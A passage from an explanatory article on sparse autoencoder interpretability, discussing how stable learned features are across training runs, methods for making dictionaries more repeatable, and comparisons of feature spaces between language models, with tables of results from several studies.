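| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
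| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several different numbers of active features, and JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each feature. The L1 autoencoders reconstructed the activations less well at similar sparsity, which may be part of why they were more stable. But the L1 autoencoder with 91 active features explained almost the same share of the variance as the TopK autoencoder with 32, and the L1 autoencoder still had far fewer unstable features.

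Dictionaries may also look alike because their training started from the same weights. Google used the same seed for every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, according to a personal communication that Paulo and Belrose cite. Some of the similarity between maps of neighbouring layers of Gemma-2-2b may therefore come from shared starting weights, although neighbouring layers also have similar activations.

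### Which features come back?

In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues used 96 TopK autoencoders with 64 active features per token. On average, a feature's probability of reappearing in another run was about 0.75. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They mostly responded to spelling, such as "Tor" or "wr" at the start of a word. Stable features more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or groups of related words, such as words for uncertainty or the phrase "so as to". Among features with reasonably accurate labels, "substring" appeared in the labels of 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0% respectively. GPT-5 correctly sorted 88 of 100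 features into the two groups after reading only their labels and some labelled examples.

Unstable features also contributed less to the autoencoder's reconstruction. The researchers switched off randomly chosen stable features in one test and four times as many unstable ones in another, to make up for the unstable ones firing less often. Switching off the stable features still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions much more.

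This is fairly reassuring for feature maps, because the neighbourhoods that people find interesting consist of features for subjects such as immunology, which seem more like the stable group. But very large dictionaries contain many features that rarely fire, and nobody has measured how likely features are to reappear when training is repeated with a dictionary as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

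The results also varied between models. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, where Li and colleagues found lobes, only 1.3% of the features in a TopK dictionary of 16,384 were unstable and 56.3% were stable. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries were less stable, but that was not always true here. When the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the unstable share fell from 21.9% to 8.8% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6.2% to 46.8% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M. In GPT-2, the unstable share fell with more training text, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

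Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 model with random weights. Hardly any features reappeared reliably across training runs, although their labels could still get high scores. Reappearance therefore distinguished a trained model from a random one when label scores could not, so it is a useful check on a dot with a convincing label.

### Different dots, same region

A feature from one run may fail to reappear in a second because the second run missed the concept, or because it represents the same concept with different directions. Suppose a concept's activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. Run A places three features in the plane of the circle at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and run B places its three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Every feature in run B is 60 degrees from the nearest one in run A, so the best cosine is 0.5 and none match.

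Yet both runs cover the same plane. Run B's feature at 60 degrees, for example, is the sum of run A's features at 0 and 120 degrees:

(1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87)

Each run's features can rebuild any point on the circle with at most two active. The active features' strengths add up to 1.65 on average in both runs, so the sparsity penalty is the same and the seed determines which arrangement training finds. If the activations were concentrated at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, run A would need one active feature for each point and run B would need two. Training would then favour run A's arrangement whatever the seed.

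Three features are a special case. When four or more features are evenly spaced around a circle, every feature in one run is within 45 degrees of a feature in the other, which is just close enough to count as a match. A mismatch among many features is possible only in more than two dimensions.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this kind of mismatch in GPT-2. Using a measure that allows for some dimensions mattering more than others, they estimated that the unstable features occupy about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable features. They also found that the main directions of the unstable features in one run account for the unstable features in another run nearly as well as for those in their own run.

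The "low-dimensional subspace" has 450 dimensions, which is well over half the space. Even a random subspace of that size would contain 59% of the squared length of a typical vector, so a good deal of overlap is inevitable. A second test gives stronger evidence that unstable features tend to lie in the same part of the space in each run, even though their individual directions change. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions in one run, and it worked about equally well on another run, with an F1 score of about 0.7.

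They also showed with artificial data that a shared subspace can cause instability. They created 100 true features in 32 dimensions, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although the runs agreed on their subspace much better than chance. If the learned directions had covered the plane evenly, they would have had close matches in other runs, so the autoencoders must have left gaps in the plane or learned directions partly outside it.

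In this experiment the 20 features had definite directions, and the autoencoders failed to find them. A feature that changes from run to run may therefore still correspond to a definite concept in the model. The experiment shows that this mechanism can produce unstable features, but Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that it explains all unstable features in real models.

Features that span the same subspace don't necessarily form a cluster on a map. In the example with three features, the directions within each run have pairwise cosines of −0.5, so nothing would lead UMAP to put them together. For a region to persist on the map, its features need something in common besides the subspace.

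Suppose each of two runs has 50 features about San Francisco, with directions

wᵢ = (g + uᵢ)/√2

where g is a component they all share and uᵢ is specific to feature i, all of length 1 and at right angles. As in the absorption example, any two features in the same run then have a cosine of 0.5. The second run has the same g, and its specific parts occupy the same 50 dimensions but point along randomly rotated axes.

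A feature's best match in the other run would then typically have a cosine of about 0.66, and about nine in ten features would have no match with a cosine of 0.7 or higher. But the average directions of the two clusters would have a cosine of 0.98. On a combined map, the features of both runs would form one San Francisco cluster, so the region would persist even though hardly any dot would have a counterpart in the other run.

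Whether this happens on real maps is an open question. Paulo and Belrose compared single features, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared subspaces, but neither group checked whether clusters, lobes or UMAP neighbourhoods reappear. No published study seems to have done so.

Researchers could test clusters by pooling the decoder directions from several runs, clustering them in the full space, and checking whether each cluster contains features from every run. They could test lobes by finding them separately in each run and checking whether the same blocks of text activate them. The lobes seem more likely to persist because each contains thousands of features, while losing one feature from a cluster of three base64 features would change it considerably.

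### Can training be made more repeatable?

Archetypal autoencoders, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025 for vision models, require each decoder direction to be a weighted average of fixed reference points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The reference points are typically the centres of k-means clusters of the activations. A relaxed version lets each direction move a limited distance from its average. Fel and colleagues reported that different runs produced more similar dictionaries.

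Brzozowski and Chung argue that this similarity comes from how the runs began. K-means run on the same data with the same seed returns the same reference points, and each decoder direction starts exactly at one of them, so the two dictionaries are identical before training. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilisation, where runs that started in different places move closer together. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data determine the result.

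The tests used images of rabbits and layer 6 of Pythia-160M. The distances in the table are averages of 1 minus the cosine similarity after one-to-one matching, so lower values mean more similar runs.

| Autoencoder | Distance, images | Distance, Pythia | Variance explained, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 | 75.8% |
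| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 | 91.4% |

An ordinary TopK autoencoder that started from the same reference points was more repeatable and reconstructed the activations better than the archetypal one. In a separate experiment on Pythia, the researchers gave archetypal autoencoders different random starts. Over 50 million tokens, the average distance from a direction to its nearest counterpart fell from about 0.88 to 0.35, while for ordinary TopK autoencoders it fell to 0.17, so the archetypal constraint seemed to make the runs converge more slowly.

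This is strong evidence about these settings, but they cover one layer of one language model and one type of image, and the researchers did not try other hyperparameters. The results also leave open whether the constraint has other benefits.

The same paper notes that cosine similarity can mislead when all the vectors share a large average component. The k-means centres for Pythia had an average cosine of 0.36 with one another, which fell to 0.002 once the researchers subtracted the mean activation. Any method that keeps directions near the mean will look stable by cosine similarity. A feature map could have the same problem if the autoencoder's offset did not absorb the mean activation.

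Starting both training runs from the same initialization is still a practical way to get the same map twice. But agreement between those runs doesn't confirm that the map is accurate, just as a fixed starting layout can make UMAP repeatable without making it accurate.

In another paper, Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, propose their own method. If an activation is c times a feature's decoder direction w and only that feature fires, its strength must be c for a perfect reconstruction. Ignoring the offsets, this means that the encoder direction e must satisfy

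e·w = 1

Ordinary training doesn't enforce this condition, and many features end up with a product near 0. Aligned training builds the condition into the encoder, which leaves fewer ways for two runs to differ. It reduced dead features to almost none on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2b. In tests on Gemma, the dictionaries from different seeds were also more similar throughout training.

Brzozowski and Chung show the gain in similarity in a chart without giving numbers. Some of it may come from fewer dead features, which rarely match across runs. Comparing only features that are alive in both methods would show whether the live features also agree more.

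Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder directions from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new autoencoder from the 16,384 directions that had reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary autoencoder and performed similarly on standard tests. Its features were much more stable, although some became less stable during the extra training.

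Their scores could also improve a map without changing the autoencoder it shows. Researchers could train a few more copies with different seeds and colour each dot by how often its feature reappeared, so readers could see which parts of a cluster depend on the seed.

### Comparing different models

Two language models usually have activations with different numbers of dimensions, so researchers can't compute the cosine between their decoder directions. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) instead ran the same text through both models and paired each feature in one dictionary with the feature in the other whose activations had the highest correlation with its own. They dropped pairs that mainly fired on punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose top tokens had no word in common, and pairs in which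 several features were matched to the same one. This typically left about 20% of the pairs.

They then compared the arrangement of the paired features with two measures. SVCCA (singular value canonical correlation analysis) finds directions in the two spaces along which the paired features are most correlated, and averages the correlations. It allows each space to be stretched as well as rotated, so it can give a high score even when distances differ. RSA (representational similarity analysis) is closer to comparing two maps, because it computes the distances between all pairs of features in each model and then the rank correlation between the two sets of distances.

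Layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B had an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features. Their RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. So the two dictionaries arrange their matched features in related ways, but the distances between features in one model only weakly predict those in the other.

Even two versions of the same model, Gemma-1-2B with and without instruction tuning, scored only 0.25 on RSA at layer 12, though they scored 0.84 on SVCCA. Much of the difference could come from training the two autoencoders separately, in which case a low score between unrelated models would be weak evidence that the models themselves differ.

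Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features for particular subjects, choosing the features by looking for keywords among the tokens that activated each one most. The table gives SVCCA scores, with the average for shuffled pairs from the same group in brackets.

| Subject | Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m | Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Emotions | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.12) |
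| Countries | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.17) |

Every result was statistically significant except the one for countries in the Gemma models. These comparisons are the closest existing test of whether regions of a map carry over between models. But keywords defined the groups, so the features in a group need not form a cluster in either model. The high scores mean that features within a group, such as those for months and days, are arranged in related ways in the two models.

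Keeping only features that respond to some of the same words in both models probably raises the scores as well. The pairing used at most 30,000 tokens of text, in which a feature that fires once in 10,000 tokens would fire about three times. That is too few for a reliable correlation, so the comparison is more informative about common features than rare ones.

Lan and colleagues compared only closely related models with the same tokeniser, so it is unclear whether less similar models would agree as much. When they used autoencoders they had trained themselves on 100 million tokens, only 2% to 4% of the pairs passed the filters, compared with 20% to 30% for public autoencoders, some of which were trained on about 8 billion. Poorly trained autoencoders can therefore make two models look less alike than they are.
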